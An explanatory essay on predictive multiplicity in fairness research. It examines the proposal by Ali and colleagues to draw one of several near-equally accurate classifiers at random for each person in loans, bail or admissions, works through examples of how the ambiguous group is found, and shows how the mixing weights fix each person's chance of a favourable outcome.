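# Random decisions under model uncertainty: is it fairer to give most people a chance of a favourable outcome?

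## Model uncertainty, favourable outcomes and decisions made by chance

Banks, courts, universities and employers use statistical models to help decide who gets a loan, release before trial, a university place or a job. For most such tasks, a developer can build several models that make about the same number of mistakes overall but give different answers about particular people. The result for those people depends on which model the institution adopts. Ali, Lahoti and Gummadi (2021), in *Accounting for Model Uncertainty in Algorithmic Discrimination*, proposed that institutions settle these cases by chance, and argued that people would find this more desirable than a fixed answer from a single model. The proposal raises the technical question of how to find the people concerned and the much older question of when it is fair to draw lots.

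### From features to a decision

A classifier is a rule that takes what an institution knows about a person and returns a label, such as "will repay" or "will not repay". The things it knows, for example income and credit history, are the person's features. *Classification*, a chapter of an online textbook on fairness in machine learning, sets out the usual construction. A model first condenses the features into one number, the score. Ideally the score equals the share of people with those features who turn out to repay:

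r(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x)

where x stands for the features and Y = 1 means that the borrower repays. A threshold t then turns the score into a decision. The bank lends if r(x) is greater than t and refuses otherwise.

The best threshold depends on how much each kind of mistake costs. If lending to a defaulter costs the bank as much as turning away a good borrower, a threshold of 0.5 minimises the expected cost. If the bad loan costs four times as much, lending makes sense only when 4(1 − r) is less than r, so the score r must be above 0.8. Ali and colleagues use a geometric version of the same idea, in which the score is a person's signed distance from a boundary in feature space and the threshold is zero. Two people with almost the same features can therefore get opposite decisions if the boundary runs between them.

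The favourable outcome is the result that the person wants, which may differ from the one that datasets usually label "positive". In the COMPAS data on criminal defendants, which the news organisation ProPublica compiled, the positive label means that the defendant reoffends within two years, so the favourable outcome for the defendant is the negative label.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

A score of one half can arise for two quite different reasons, and Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate them with a coin and a word. Someone who knows that a coin is fair can still offer only even odds on the next toss, and watching more tosses will not help. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance in the outcome itself. Now ask a person who speaks no Swahili whether "kichwa" means "head" or "tail". The odds may again be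 even, but a dictionary would settle the matter. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. Ali and colleagues call it model uncertainty, and mean by that both ignorance of the best model and shortage of data. (Hüllermeier and Waegeman keep "model uncertainty" for doubt about which type of model to fit, and call the doubt that remains within a type "approximation uncertainty".)

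A single probability does not distinguish a known chance from an unknown one. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability α. If α is known to be one half, the probability of heads is one half. It is also one half if every value of α between 0 and 1 is equally likely, because those values average one half. Similarly, a bank that sees only an applicant's score of 0.5 cannot tell whether the score is based on records of a thousand similar borrowers, half of whom defaulted, or on hardly any records.

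The line between the two kinds of uncertainty is not fixed either. Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe two classes that overlap when the data contain one feature but separate cleanly when a second is added, so the apparent noise was due to missing information. A lender might therefore change the kind of uncertainty it faces by adding a question to the application form, which complicates any argument that institutions should treat the two kinds differently.

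### Two models for university admissions

Predictive multiplicity occurs when several models are nearly equal in accuracy but give some people different predictions. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025), in *Systemizing Multiplicity*, trace the idea to the statistician Leo Breiman, who in 2001 wrote of a "Rashomon effect", named after the Kurosawa film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Researchers define "nearly equal" by choosing a margin, ε, and including every model whose error rate is within ε of the best model's. With a margin of 0.01, a model qualifies if it makes at most one more mistake per hundred people than the best model.

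*Designing Fair Decision-Making Systems* (Ali, 2024), a doctoral thesis that develops the 2021 work, gives a small example. A university predicts which applicants to admit from their school grades and extra-curricular activities, each rated either good or bad. It has two equally accurate models, one giving more weight to grades and the other to activities.

| Applicant | Grades model | Activities model | Status |
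|---|---|---|---|
| Good grades, good activities | Admit | Admit | Unambiguous |
| Good grades, bad activities | Admit | Refuse | Ambiguous |
| Bad grades, good activities | Refuse | Admit | Ambiguous |
| Bad grades, bad activities | Refuse | Refuse | Unambiguous |

The two middle rows make up the ambiguous region. Developers find it in real data by searching for near-equal models and recording where their predictions differ.

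The two models can be equally accurate. Suppose the university has records of ten past students with good grades and bad activities and ten with the opposite profile, and five in each group did well. The grades model would have admitted the first group and refused the second, so it would have been right about ten of the twenty. The activities model would have done the reverse and also been right about ten. Records of a thousand students of each kind might show that 60 per cent of the first group do well, against 40 per cent of the second. The grades model would then be better, and the earlier tie would have been due to model uncertainty. But the larger records might instead show that half of each group do well, in which case noise in the outcome produced the tie and more data of this sort would not break it.

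Ali and colleagues treat disagreement between models that perform almost equally well as a sign of model uncertainty, assuming the developer has considered models flexible enough for the data. They accept that the ambiguous region may also contain some noise. An unambiguous decision can still be wrong. A student who is good on both counts may drop out in the first year, in which case both models made the same mistake.

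For the people in the middle rows, the outcome depends on which model the university chooses, and accuracy gives it no reason to prefer either. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) describes the same situation in medicine, where choosing one of several equally good models is effectively arbitrary for the patients whose predictions would differ under another. The example assumes that the university follows its model. Many institutions have a person review the model's prediction before a decision is made, and *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) points out that research on multiplicity generally does not test whether differences between models still affect decisions after that review.

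### Deterministic and stochastic decisions

Ana is an applicant with good grades and bad activities, and Ben is one with bad grades and good activities. If the university adopts the grades model, it will admit Ana and refuse Ben every time it runs the process. This decision is deterministic because, once the university has chosen the model, a person's features determine the result.

A deterministic decision can still depend on chance. Developers commonly start training a model from a random number, called the seed, and Ganesh and colleagues list the choice of seed among the arbitrary choices that shape the final model. Ben's refusal might be a result of the seed. In that case, nobody would have intended to hold a lottery or be able to tell Ben what his chances had been.

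In a stochastic decision, the institution sets the probabilities beforehand and then makes a random draw. Suppose that for each applicant the university picks the grades model with probability w and the activities model with probability 1 − w. Ana's chance of a place is then w and Ben's is 1 − w, so they have equal chances if w = 0.5, and chances of 70 and 30 per cent respectively if w = 0.7. An applicant who is good on both counts gets in whichever model is drawn, and one who is bad on both never does. With more than two models, a person's chance is the sum of the probabilities of the models that would give that person the favourable outcome.

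Whether this is fair depends partly on whether we compare people's chances before the draw (ex ante) or what they have afterwards (ex post). The grades model gives Ana a place and Ben none, so they are unequal both ex ante and ex post. An even draw makes them equal ex ante, but they may well be unequal ex post.

If a second applicant has exactly Ben's features, the grades model refuses both, so they receive the same outcome. With a separate even draw for each, the probability that only one of them gets in is one half. The draw removes the inequality of chances between Ana and Ben, but it can give people with identical features different outcomes, as Ali acknowledges.

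### The proposal and its claim

Under the proposal, an institution would draw one of its near-equal models at random for each decision and apply that model's prediction. The claimed advantage over a deterministic decision is that most of the people affected have some chance of the favourable outcome.

In the 2021 paper, Ali and colleagues mainly want to equalise error rates between groups, such as racial groups, inside the ambiguous region, and they present the chance for individuals as an additional benefit. They write cautiously that "many datapoints" (people's records) in the region have a non-zero probability of a favourable outcome, and that "most datapoints" affected have some chance of one. Ali repeats "many" and "most" in the thesis chapter based on the paper, but makes a stronger claim in the closing discussion, that the approach gives "every individual in such regions a nonzero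 chance".

The stronger wording needs a condition. Ben is in the ambiguous region because at least one near-equal model would admit him, but he has a chance only if the university gives such a model a probability above zero. The 2021 procedure allows a probability of zero, so if w were 1, Ben would have no chance. "Most" is therefore the safer word, but it still covers only the people on whom the models disagree. Applicants who are bad on both counts gain nothing. The claim also sets no minimum chance, so one in a thousand would satisfy it.

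### Limited and unlimited places

Some decisions have no fixed number of favourable outcomes. A bank can judge each loan application on its own, and a court can do the same with release before trial, because one person's success does not reduce another's chance. A bank's funds eventually run out, but within wide limits it does not need to compare applicants with each other. Classifiers suit these decisions because a threshold applies to each score separately.

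In other decisions, more people could reasonably be given a place than there are places. Universities usually face this problem, and *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) addresses it for funders and conference organisers. Suppose a university has 20 places left and 40 ambiguous applicants. If it held a separate draw for each applicant, with an even chance of admission, it would admit 20 on average, but exactly 20 only about one time in eight. It would do better to draw 20 names from the 40. Each applicant would still have an even chance, but the chances would be linked. If Ana's name came out first, Ben's chance would fall from 20 in 40 to 19 in 39.

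When there are too few places, somebody must go without under any procedure, and a draw is one way of deciding who. But nobody has to go without if the number of places isn't fixed. In the invented records above, a rule that admits both mixed groups also classifies ten of the twenty students correctly. A university with enough room could admit both Ana and Ben with no measured loss of accuracy, so a draw that turns one of them away needs a justification beyond the tie between the models.

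### What the argument has to answer

The case for drawing lots depends first on identifying who should be included. The size of the ambiguous region varies with the margin ε and with the models a developer happens to try. It would be odd to use a lottery to remedy the arbitrary choice of a model if the choice of who enters the lottery is also arbitrary.

If Ben loses, he has no place, just as under the grades model. Anyone making the argument must then explain what he received by having had a chance, and how large that chance should have been. It may matter whether he can try elsewhere. Ganesh and colleagues think some arbitrariness is tolerable in hiring, where people apply to many firms, but much more troubling in law and medicine, where a person typically faces a single decision with no equivalent alternative.

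It is also unclear why uncertainty should call for a draw. Hüllermeier and Waegeman observe that a decision-maker can often decline to decide, wait, or collect the missing information. They also report a common Bayesian argument that the source of the uncertainty may be irrelevant when someone must decide at once, in which case model uncertainty would provide no special reason for a lottery. Any benefit of a draw also has to be weighed against the complaint of Ben's double, who had the same file and got a different letter. Institutions would have to use these draws on real applicants, so it matters whether people regard them as fair, and how much their opinion should count if they do not.

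## Finding the people whose outcome depends on the choice of model

An institution has to find its ambiguous applicants before it can draw lots among them. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun, 2019) supplied the definitions and search methods that Ali and colleagues later adapted.

### Ambiguity and discrepancy

The developer starts with a class of models, H. This might be all linear models, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold. The model in H with the lowest error rate R on the training records is the baseline, h₀. With a margin of ε, the set of near-equal models is:

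S(ε) = {h in H : R(h) ≤ R(h₀) + ε}

The margin can be zero, but Marx and colleagues usually set it higher, because a model that does slightly worse on the training records may do better on new people. They recommend a margin wide enough that the set probably includes the model that will perform best in use. Developers can estimate a suitable margin by resampling their records and measuring how much the error rates change. Ali and colleagues leave the choice of margin to experts on the task, and use 0.01 for their real data.

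Ambiguity is the share of people to whom at least one near-equal model gives a different prediction from the baseline. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that would change if the institution replaced the baseline with a single other near-equal model. For n people, with 1[…] equal to 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise:

ambiguity = (1/n) Σᵢ max_{h in S(ε)} 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)]

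discrepancy = max_{h in S(ε)} (1/n) Σᵢ 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)]

Suppose a lender has records of ten past borrowers and three models. All three models are right about six of the borrowers. The table shows the other four.

| Borrower | What happened | Baseline | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Repaid | Lend | Refuse | Lend |
| 2 | Repaid | Refuse | Lend | Refuse |
| 3 | Defaulted | Refuse | Refuse | Lend |
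| 4 | Defaulted | Lend | Lend | Lend |
| Errors out of ten | | 2 | 2 | 3 |

With a margin of zero, only model A is near-equal to the baseline. It changes the predictions for borrowers 1 and 2, so ambiguity and discrepancy are both 20 per cent. With a margin of 0.1, model B also qualifies and borrower 3 becomes ambiguous, which raises ambiguity to 30 per cent. Discrepancy stays at 20 per cent because neither model changes more than two predictions. Borrower 4 is unambiguous at both margins, although all three models are wrong about that loan.

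Marx and colleagues prove that discrepancy is at most 2R(h₀) + ε. The bound holds because two yes-or-no predictions can differ only if one of them is wrong, so the number of disagreements between two models cannot exceed the sum of their errors.

Ambiguity can be higher than discrepancy because different models may disagree with the baseline about different people. In an example from the same paper, 100 people have two yes-or-no features, with 25 people for each combination. The outcome is positive only when exactly one feature is present. Four linear models tie for best, each wrong about a different group of 25. Any two of them disagree about 50 people, so discrepancy is 50 per cent. At least two of the models disagree about each person, so ambiguity is 100 per cent. For a lottery, ambiguity is the relevant measure because it counts everyone who might enter.

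### Searching for models that disagree

A developer can't list every linear model, so Marx and colleagues search for the ones that matter. Their first search looks for the model that gives the most people a different prediction from the baseline while performing nearly as well. The discrepancy is the proportion of people for whom the two models' predictions differ.

For each person, the second search finds the most accurate model that gives the opposite prediction from the baseline. If that model's error rate is within the margin, the person is ambiguous. Otherwise, no near-equal model in the class would change the decision. Repeating this for everyone gives the ambiguity. It also gives the lowest error rate at which each person's prediction flips, so the developer can calculate the ambiguity for any other margin without searching again.

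Marx and colleagues solve both problems by mixed-integer programming, an optimisation method in which some unknowns must be whole numbers, here ones and zeros that record, for example, whether the model is wrong about each person. The software gives an exact answer if it finishes, and an upper and a lower bound if it doesn't. But the method works only for linear models and is slow. When Ali and colleagues tried both exact searches on the COMPAS data and on records of police stops in New York, they had no results after several hours.

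They therefore replaced the counts with smooth quantities, which makes the problems convex. In a convex problem any solution that is best in its neighbourhood is also best overall, so standard software can find it quickly. In place of the number of errors they use logistic loss, which grows as a prediction moves further to the wrong side of the boundary. For the first search, they multiply each person's signed distance from the new model's boundary, d_θ(x), by the distance from the baseline's, d_best(x), and require that

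(1/N) Σ max(0, d_θ(x) · d_best(x)) ≤ γ

where N is the number of people. The product is positive when both models put the person on the same side. People on whom the models disagree add nothing to the sum, so a smaller γ pushes the new model towards more disagreement. The developer trains many models with different values of γ (1,000 for COMPAS) and keeps those within the margin on a separate set of records. The second search simply requires the chosen person's distance to change sign. Both versions also work for some nonlinear models.

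Ali and colleagues report that, on synthetic data, the approximations were up to 10,000 times faster than the exact searches and found regions of similar size. At a margin of 0.05, the exact person-by-person search marked 38 per cent of points as ambiguous and the approximate one 36 per cent. For the other search, the exact version marked 19 per cent and the approximate one 17 per cent.

The choice between the two searches made much more difference than the approximation did. At a margin of 0.01 on COMPAS, the approximate search for overall disagreement marked 12 per cent of people as ambiguous, while the person-by-person search marked 50 per cent. On the New York data, the figures were 12 and 53 per cent. Marx and colleagues found a similar gap on COMPAS between their exact search and a cruder method of training 1,100 logistic regression models with different settings and comparing the good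 ones.

| Method used on COMPAS | Share of people ambiguous |
|---|---|
| Varying the training settings (Marx and colleagues) | 10% |
| Approximate search for overall disagreement (Ali and colleagues) | 12% |
| Exact search, person by person (Marx and colleagues) | 44% |
| Approximate search, person by person (Ali and colleagues) | 50% |

The two teams prepared the data differently, so their figures are not strictly comparable. But within each team's work, who enters the lottery depends on the search method. With the same data and the same kind of model, a large group of defendants would get a fixed decision under one method and a draw under the other.

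An institution could partly solve this problem by committing to the person-by-person search. The lower figures are best read as undercounts, because the methods behind them never check whether a near-equal model exists that would change a particular person's outcome. The institution would still have to choose a margin, and on the invented data the region found by the approximate version of the search grew from 26 per cent at a margin of 0.03 to 51 per cent at 0.09.

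### Retraining on resampled records

Developers can also produce near-equal models without searching for disagreement. One common method is to make a new data file by drawing records at random from the training data, putting each back after it is drawn, so that some records appear several times and others not at all. The developer trains a model on the new file and repeats the process, perhaps a thousand times. If a person's prediction changes from file to file, it depends on which records happened to be in the data, which is close to what model uncertainty means when the cause is a shortage of data. The method also gives the share of models that favour each person, which some proposed lotteries use to set people's chances.

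Ganesh and colleagues point out that retrained models are not guaranteed to perform almost equally well, so the developer has to discard those outside the margin. The remaining models are the ones that training tends to produce, so a rare model that would change someone's decision may never turn up. Marx and colleagues therefore warn that samples of models can understate how many people's outcomes depend on the choice of model.

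How the models are varied matters more than how many there are. *Allocation Multiplicity* (Jain, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways of producing near-equal models for choosing patients for a care programme. In one setting, with places for a quarter of the patients, resampling the data gave 997 near-equal models and 997 different lists of patients. Slightly altering the internal weights of a trained neural network gave 999 models but only 54 lists. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) found that small sets of models revealed nearly as much ambiguity as about two million, provided that the developer varied both the data and the models' parameters.

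Adding models to an existing set can never reduce its ambiguity. But a larger set produced in a different way may have less ambiguity than a smaller one, as *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) found when comparing several sources of randomness in training. In the same experiments, ambiguity tended to level off at moderate margins. If that held for a lender's data, the exact margin would matter less above that point, but many applicants would already be in the ambiguous region.

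### How many people are ambiguous

Estimates vary widely between tasks. Using a margin of one percentage point, Marx and colleagues found ambiguity of 4 to 53 per cent across eight American datasets on reoffending and failure to appear in court. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, ambiguity reached about 50 per cent on one dataset but was typically below 20 per cent on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images.

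Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. From records of about 17,500 releases they built simple scoring models with whole-number weights, and gathered 78 near-equal ones at a margin of 0.01. They tested these on people released in 2019. Two models picked at random agreed about a person 91 per cent of the time, and all 78 agreed about nearly 70 per cent of people, which left about 30 per cent in the ambiguous region.

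They compared this agreement with the lowest level that the models' error rates would allow. If r out of K models are wrong about someone, r(K − r) pairs of models disagree about that person. Total disagreement is greatest when the errors are spread evenly over everyone. For instance, if 78 models were each wrong about 30 per cent of people, average agreement could be as low as 57 per cent. The Catalan models mostly made mistakes about the same people, so their agreement was far above their own minimum, and a calculation from error rates alone would have greatly overstated their disagreement.

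The 91 per cent is higher than the share of people whose prediction is the same under every model. A defendant is ambiguous if just one of the 78 models predicts differently from the rest, yet two models picked at random will still agree about that defendant 97 per cent of the time. Besides accuracy, Singh and Castillo required that predicted risk not fall when an adverse factor was present and that error rates be similar across groups. They suggest that these conditions may explain why they saw less disagreement than earlier work on COMPAS. They did not check for each person whether some other model that was nearly as good would change the prediction, so 30 per cent may be an undercount of ambiguous defendants.

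### Disagreement as evidence of model uncertainty

Ali and colleagues link disagreement between models to model uncertainty, which assumes that the class of models is rich enough to capture the true pattern. If all the models in such a class that perform almost equally well agree about a person and are wrong, the mistake must come from noise. Where there are too few data to determine the right prediction, the models will disagree, so all the errors due to model uncertainty should lie in the ambiguous region.

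They tested this on invented data with two large clusters of 4,500 points each and four sparse clusters of 250 each. By design, only the sparse clusters had model uncertainty. They then flipped up to 20 per cent of the labels at random, and the search still marked the sparse clusters as ambiguous. This is good evidence that evenly spread noise does not mislead the method. But even with a fifth of the labels flipped, about three-quarters of the points in each large cluster had the majority label, so the test had no large group of people whose outcomes were close to even odds.

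Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025), in *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, show what happens to such people. In their theory each person's true probability p of the outcome is known, so there is no model uncertainty at all. Changing one person's prediction away from the best one lowers expected accuracy by |2p − 1|/N. For someone with even odds, the change costs nothing. Among 1,000 people, changing the prediction for someone with a probability of 0.55 costs 0.0001, so a margin of 0.01 leaves room for 100 such changes. Near-equal models can therefore disagree purely because of noise. In a large dataset, the share of near-equal models that depart from the best prediction for a given person approaches

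q = 1 / (1 + exp(C · |2p − 1|))

where C depends on the margin and the data. The share is one half at even odds and falls as the outcome becomes more certain. At a margin of 0.02, the average was 12 per cent on a German credit dataset, and 7 and 5 per cent on datasets about income and health.

Real data show signs of both causes. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun, 2022) extended ambiguity to risk scores, counting a person as ambiguous if a model that performs nearly as well moves their score by a set amount, such as 20 percentage points. Fewer than 10 per cent of people with more than 20 exact duplicates in the data were ambiguous, which fits the idea that models disagree where similar records are lacking. Yet on a mammography dataset, everyone with a baseline risk between 45 and 55 per cent was ambiguous, as one would expect if noise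 also contributed. A lottery for everyone in the region would probably include many people whose uncertainty could not be reduced by more data of the same kind.

Requiring a rich class of models causes difficulties, because the choice of class affects who counts as ambiguous. In the example of 100 people with two features, a model that could represent "exactly one feature is present" would be right about everybody, so nobody would be ambiguous at a margin of zero. A class that is too simple can also leave out people who ought to be in the region. Suppose only 10 people have both features, instead of 25. One linear model is now wrong about those 10, and every other linear model is wrong about at least 25. At a margin of 0.01 nobody is ambiguous, but 10 people get a wrong prediction that a richer model would correct.

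Making the class of models as rich as possible can make everyone ambiguous. Dai and colleagues place no restriction on the class, so any combination of yes and no answers counts as a model. Among 1,000 people, changing one answer lowers accuracy by at most 0.001, so a margin of 0.01 makes every person ambiguous, including those whose outcomes are almost certain. The class has to be rich enough to capture the pattern but restricted enough that some people are not ambiguous, and Ali and colleagues' phrase "sufficiently complex" does not specify a limit. Counting how many models disagree about each person would help, since near-certain outcomes rarely change from one model to another, but the developer would then need a cut-off for that count too.

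Patient data from Jain and colleagues suggest that agreement between models is also weak evidence. Patients counted as qualified if they would have at least a certain number of chronic illnesses in the following year. Two near-equal models gave a patient the same outcome about 95 per cent of the time. Across all possible lists with the same number of qualified patients, the figure was about 75 per cent. Depending on the method, 10 to 30 per cent of qualified patients were not selected by any model.

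The comparison is demanding, because only someone who already knew next year's illnesses could draw up all those lists. Places were also scarce, so any single list had to leave out some qualified patients, but other equally useful lists would have included the patients whom the models always passed over. Jain and colleagues attribute such omissions partly to features and training data that make some qualified people look like poor candidates to every model. By Ali and colleagues' reasoning, these mistakes count as noise if the models are rich enough. But a new feature might remove them, as with the overlapping classes that Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe, and the patients would then have missed the lottery because the hospital lacked information about them.

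### Differences between groups

Ambiguity is often uneven across groups. When Marx and colleagues predicted rearrest for violent crime, 72.9 per cent of African-American defendants were ambiguous, compared with 37.2 per cent of white defendants. Watson-Daniels and colleagues predicted risk scores for rearrest in general and found a different order, with figures of 98 per cent for Hispanic, 49 per cent for white and 39 per cent for African-American defendants. In their invented data, a minority whose pattern differed from the majority's was more often ambiguous, because a model has to trade accuracy on one group against accuracy on the other.

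Which group is more exposed to the choice of model can differ between datasets. Dai and colleagues found more flipped predictions among the disadvantaged group in their credit and health data, but fewer in the income data, where more of the advantaged group had nearly even odds.

How an institution picks its models can widen the gap. In the credit data, at a margin of 0.004, a randomly chosen near-equal model changed the best prediction for 6.2 per cent of women and 5.1 per cent of men. A model chosen to equalise the rates of positive predictions changed it for 11.6 per cent of women and 3.3 per cent of men. Women were the smaller group, so each changed prediction had a larger effect on their rate of positive predictions.

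These percentages do not show whether a group would gain from a lottery, because they combine two sets of ambiguous people. A lottery gives a chance of approval to those the baseline would refuse, but it also puts those the baseline would approve at risk of refusal. An institution would have to count the two sets separately in each group.

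## Drawing a model at random for each person

Once a developer has a set of near-equal models, the institution must decide the probability of using each one. Ali and colleagues choose these probabilities so that mistakes about ambiguous people fall equally often on two groups, such as African-American and white defendants. Each person's chance of the favourable outcome is a by-product of that calculation.

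### Which errors the method equalises

A classifier's false positive rate is the share of truly negative people it labels positive, and its false negative rate is the share of truly positive people it labels negative. *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact* (Zafar, Valera and colleagues, 2016) calls differences between groups in such error rates "disparate mistreatment" and shows how to train a classifier that limits them. Methods of this kind usually count every error.

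Ali and colleagues object that some errors come from noise, which no model could avoid, and that equalising those errors can mean making new mistakes about people whose cases were clear. In their invented example, two models each classify 80 per cent of people correctly. One model's false positive rate differs by 32 percentage points between two groups, and the other's differs by 25 points in the opposite direction. A conventional fair classifier removes the gap but classifies only 68 per cent of people correctly, because it gives a negative label to many who are clearly positive. A university using such a classifier might refuse an applicant with good grades and good activities to balance its error rates, although every model of nearly equal accuracy would admit that applicant.

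One proposal is to equalise error rates only inside the ambiguous region, so that a person's outcome changes only if another near-equal model would also have changed it. This would help an institution that had to justify its decisions, because it would never have to tell a clearly qualified applicant that they were refused for the sake of group balance.

The argument assumes that errors outside the region are due to noise, but models trained on the same labels will share any fault in those labels. In the COMPAS data, a new arrest counts as reoffending. Singh and Castillo point out that arrest rates often differ between groups, so training on rearrests can reinforce bias. If the police arrest one group more readily, every near-equal model may rate its members as riskier. The models would then agree, and the method would not correct the resulting errors. A gap in error rates outside the region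 does not prove that the labels are faulty, though, because even an ideal risk score gives groups different error rates if one group has more people close to the threshold.

### Choosing the probabilities

The developer measures each model's error rates in the ambiguous region, separately for each group, using records held back from training. For a model θ, the gap g(θ) is the error rate for group 1 minus the rate for group 0. The method then chooses a probability w(θ) for every model so as to

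minimise |Σ w(θ) g(θ)|, where each w(θ) is at least 0 and they add up to 1.

The developer already knows the models' gaps, so only the probabilities are unknown, and standard software finds them quickly. The gaps can cancel if some near-equal models disadvantage one group and some the other.

Suppose the university from the earlier example also rates references, and has a third model that performs about as well as the other two but gives references the most weight. The university wants to treat rural and urban applicants equally. The table shows how often each model refuses ambiguous applicants who would have done well.

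| Model | Rural applicants wrongly refused | Urban applicants wrongly refused | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grades | 50% | 20% | +0.30 |
| Activities | 25% | 45% | −0.20 |
| References | 50% | 40% | +0.10 |

The university can eliminate the expected gap between the groups using only the grades and activities models. If it uses the grades model with probability w, the expected gap is 0.30w − 0.20(1 − w), which is zero when w = 0.4. It would then expect to refuse 35 per cent of the capable applicants in each group (0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 25 for rural applicants, and 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 45 for urban ones).

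For each new applicant, the university draws the grades model with probability 0.4 or the activities model with probability 0.6, and follows that model's prediction. It can do this without checking who is ambiguous, because when the models agree, the applicant gets the same answer from either. If the models don't use group membership, the university doesn't need to know the applicant's group either, because the developer uses that information only to set the probabilities.

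The university has to draw a model separately for each applicant. If it drew one model for the whole year's intake, each applicant's chances would be the same, but capable rural applicants would face either a 30-point disadvantage or a 20-point advantage. With separate draws and many applicants, the actual rates should stay close to 35 per cent.

Uneven probabilities arise here only because there is a third model. If the university had just the grades and activities models, each would admit the ambiguous applicants the other refused. If the grades model wrongly refused 50 per cent of a group's capable applicants in the region, the activities model would refuse the other 50 per cent. The two gaps would be equal and opposite, so an even draw would always cancel them. The references model enlarges the region, which is why the gaps in the table can differ in size.

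Gummadi also co-authored an earlier paper showing how such gaps can cancel. In *On Fairness, Diversity and Randomness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues (2017) observed that courts often assign cases to judges at random, and that using a single algorithm removes the variety of views among judges. They suggested drawing one of several classifiers at random for each person. In one of their examples, one classifier accepts two-thirds of women and no men, and another accepts one-third of men and no women. If the institution uses the first with probability one-third and the second with probability two-thirds, it accepts two-ninths of each group.

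Cancellation works for acceptance rates and error rates because their denominators stay fixed. The number of capable rural applicants is the same whichever model the university draws, so the expected error rate is a weighted average of the models' rates. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues point out that this fails for predictive value, such as the share of admitted students who do well, because each model admits a different number of people. A mixture of two models can be unfair by that measure even if each model is fair.

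### What a person's chance depends on

In symbols, a person's chance is:

p(i) = Σ w(θ), summed over the models θ that favour person i

Ana has good grades but poor activities and references, so only the grades model would admit her, and her chance of admission is 0.4. Ben is good only at activities, and his chance is 0.6. His chance is higher because the activities model has the smaller gap, which is not evidence about which of them would be the better student.

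If the grades model's gap were +0.60, the balancing probability would fall to 0.20/(0.60 + 0.20), or 0.25. Ana's chance would then drop from 0.4 to 0.25 because of how the model treated other applicants, even though her file and the three predictions about her were the same. Her chance also depends on which error rate is balanced. If the false positive gaps of the grades and activities models were −0.10 and +0.30, balancing them would require probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, and Ana's chance would rise from 0.4 to 0.75.

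This seems partly defensible. The models are almost equally accurate, so accuracy gives the university little reason to prefer any particular set of probabilities, while group balance gives it some reason. But Ana's chance is then a poor measure of what the university owes her as an individual, whereas other lotteries set people's chances by the strength of their claims.

Groups can also have equal acceptance rates while people within each group have very unequal chances. In the example with probabilities of one-third and two-thirds, two-thirds of women have a one-in-three chance of acceptance, one-third of men have a two-in-three chance, and everyone else has no chance.

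Grgić-Hlača and colleagues also give an example in which the draw does spread chances widely. Two classifiers each accept half the men and half the women, but they accept the same men and opposite halves of the women. Under an even draw, every woman has a chance of one half, while half the men always succeed and the other half never do. Both classifiers already treat the groups equally, but they suggest one could argue that the draw is fairer because neither classifier alone gives all the women an equal chance. The 2021 paper makes a similar case for ambiguous people in general.

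They mention two further benefits. An applicant who wanted to manipulate the system would have to learn about all the models and their probabilities, and crossing one model's boundary would no longer turn certain acceptance into certain refusal. The second benefit depends on how many models the institution uses. With many, the chance of acceptance can fall in small steps as an applicant's features get worse, but with two models whose boundaries run roughly parallel, there can be only one intermediate level.

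### Why an ambiguous person may have no chance

Cara has good references but poor grades and activities. She is in the ambiguous region because the references model would admit her. But the other models' probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 add up to 1, so the references model is never drawn. She has no chance of admission, even though the university has solved the optimisation perfectly, with an expected gap of zero.

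This can happen with any number of models, because the optimisation always has a solution that uses at most two. There are three cases:

- If some model has a gap of zero, the developer can give it a probability of 1.
- If some gaps are positive and others negative, the developer can take one model of each kind, with gaps a and −b. Probabilities of b/(a + b) and a/(a + b) cancel them exactly.
- If all the gaps have the same sign, no weighted average can be nearer to zero than the smallest gap. The developer can do no better than to give the model with that gap a probability of 1.

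A person has no chance if every chosen model rejects them, even if many other near-equal models would have accepted them. In the third case, if a single model has the smallest gap, the only solution is to use that model alone. Decisions are then deterministic, so each ambiguous person's chance is either zero or one.

*Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* (2018) proves a more general result, that an optimal mixture for a problem with m constraints needs at most m + 1 of the candidate models. Its purpose is practical, since a mixture of hundreds of models is hard to store and analyse. A developer who wanted to balance false positive and false negative rates between two groups would have two constraints, and so would need at most three models, if any mixture could meet them. However, reducing the number of models can remove the only one that gives a particular person a favourable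 outcome.

Other solutions may give more people a chance. The university could use the grades, activities and references models with probabilities of 0.28, 0.52 and 0.20, which would also cancel the gap and give Cara a chance of 0.20. It could also drop the grades model and use the activities model with a probability of one-third and the references model with a probability of two-thirds, which would give Cara a chance of two-thirds and Ana a chance of zero. All these solutions are equally good under the optimisation, so which one an applicant faces may depend on the software.

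Most ambiguous people may well have some chance of a favourable outcome in a particular application, especially if the solution spreads probability over many models, but the 2021 method does not ensure this. The experiments do not show how often people have no chance, because the results cover only group gaps and accuracy, not the distribution of individual chances.

### Guaranteeing a minimum chance

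A developer could guarantee a minimum chance c by adding one constraint for each ambiguous person in the records:

Σ w(θ) ≥ c, summed over the models θ that favour person i

The new constraints are linear, so the problem is still easy to solve. A positive minimum is always possible if the institution will accept some remaining gap. With K models, drawing each with equal probability gives everyone in the region at least a 1/K chance of the favourable outcome, because each of them gets it from at least one model.

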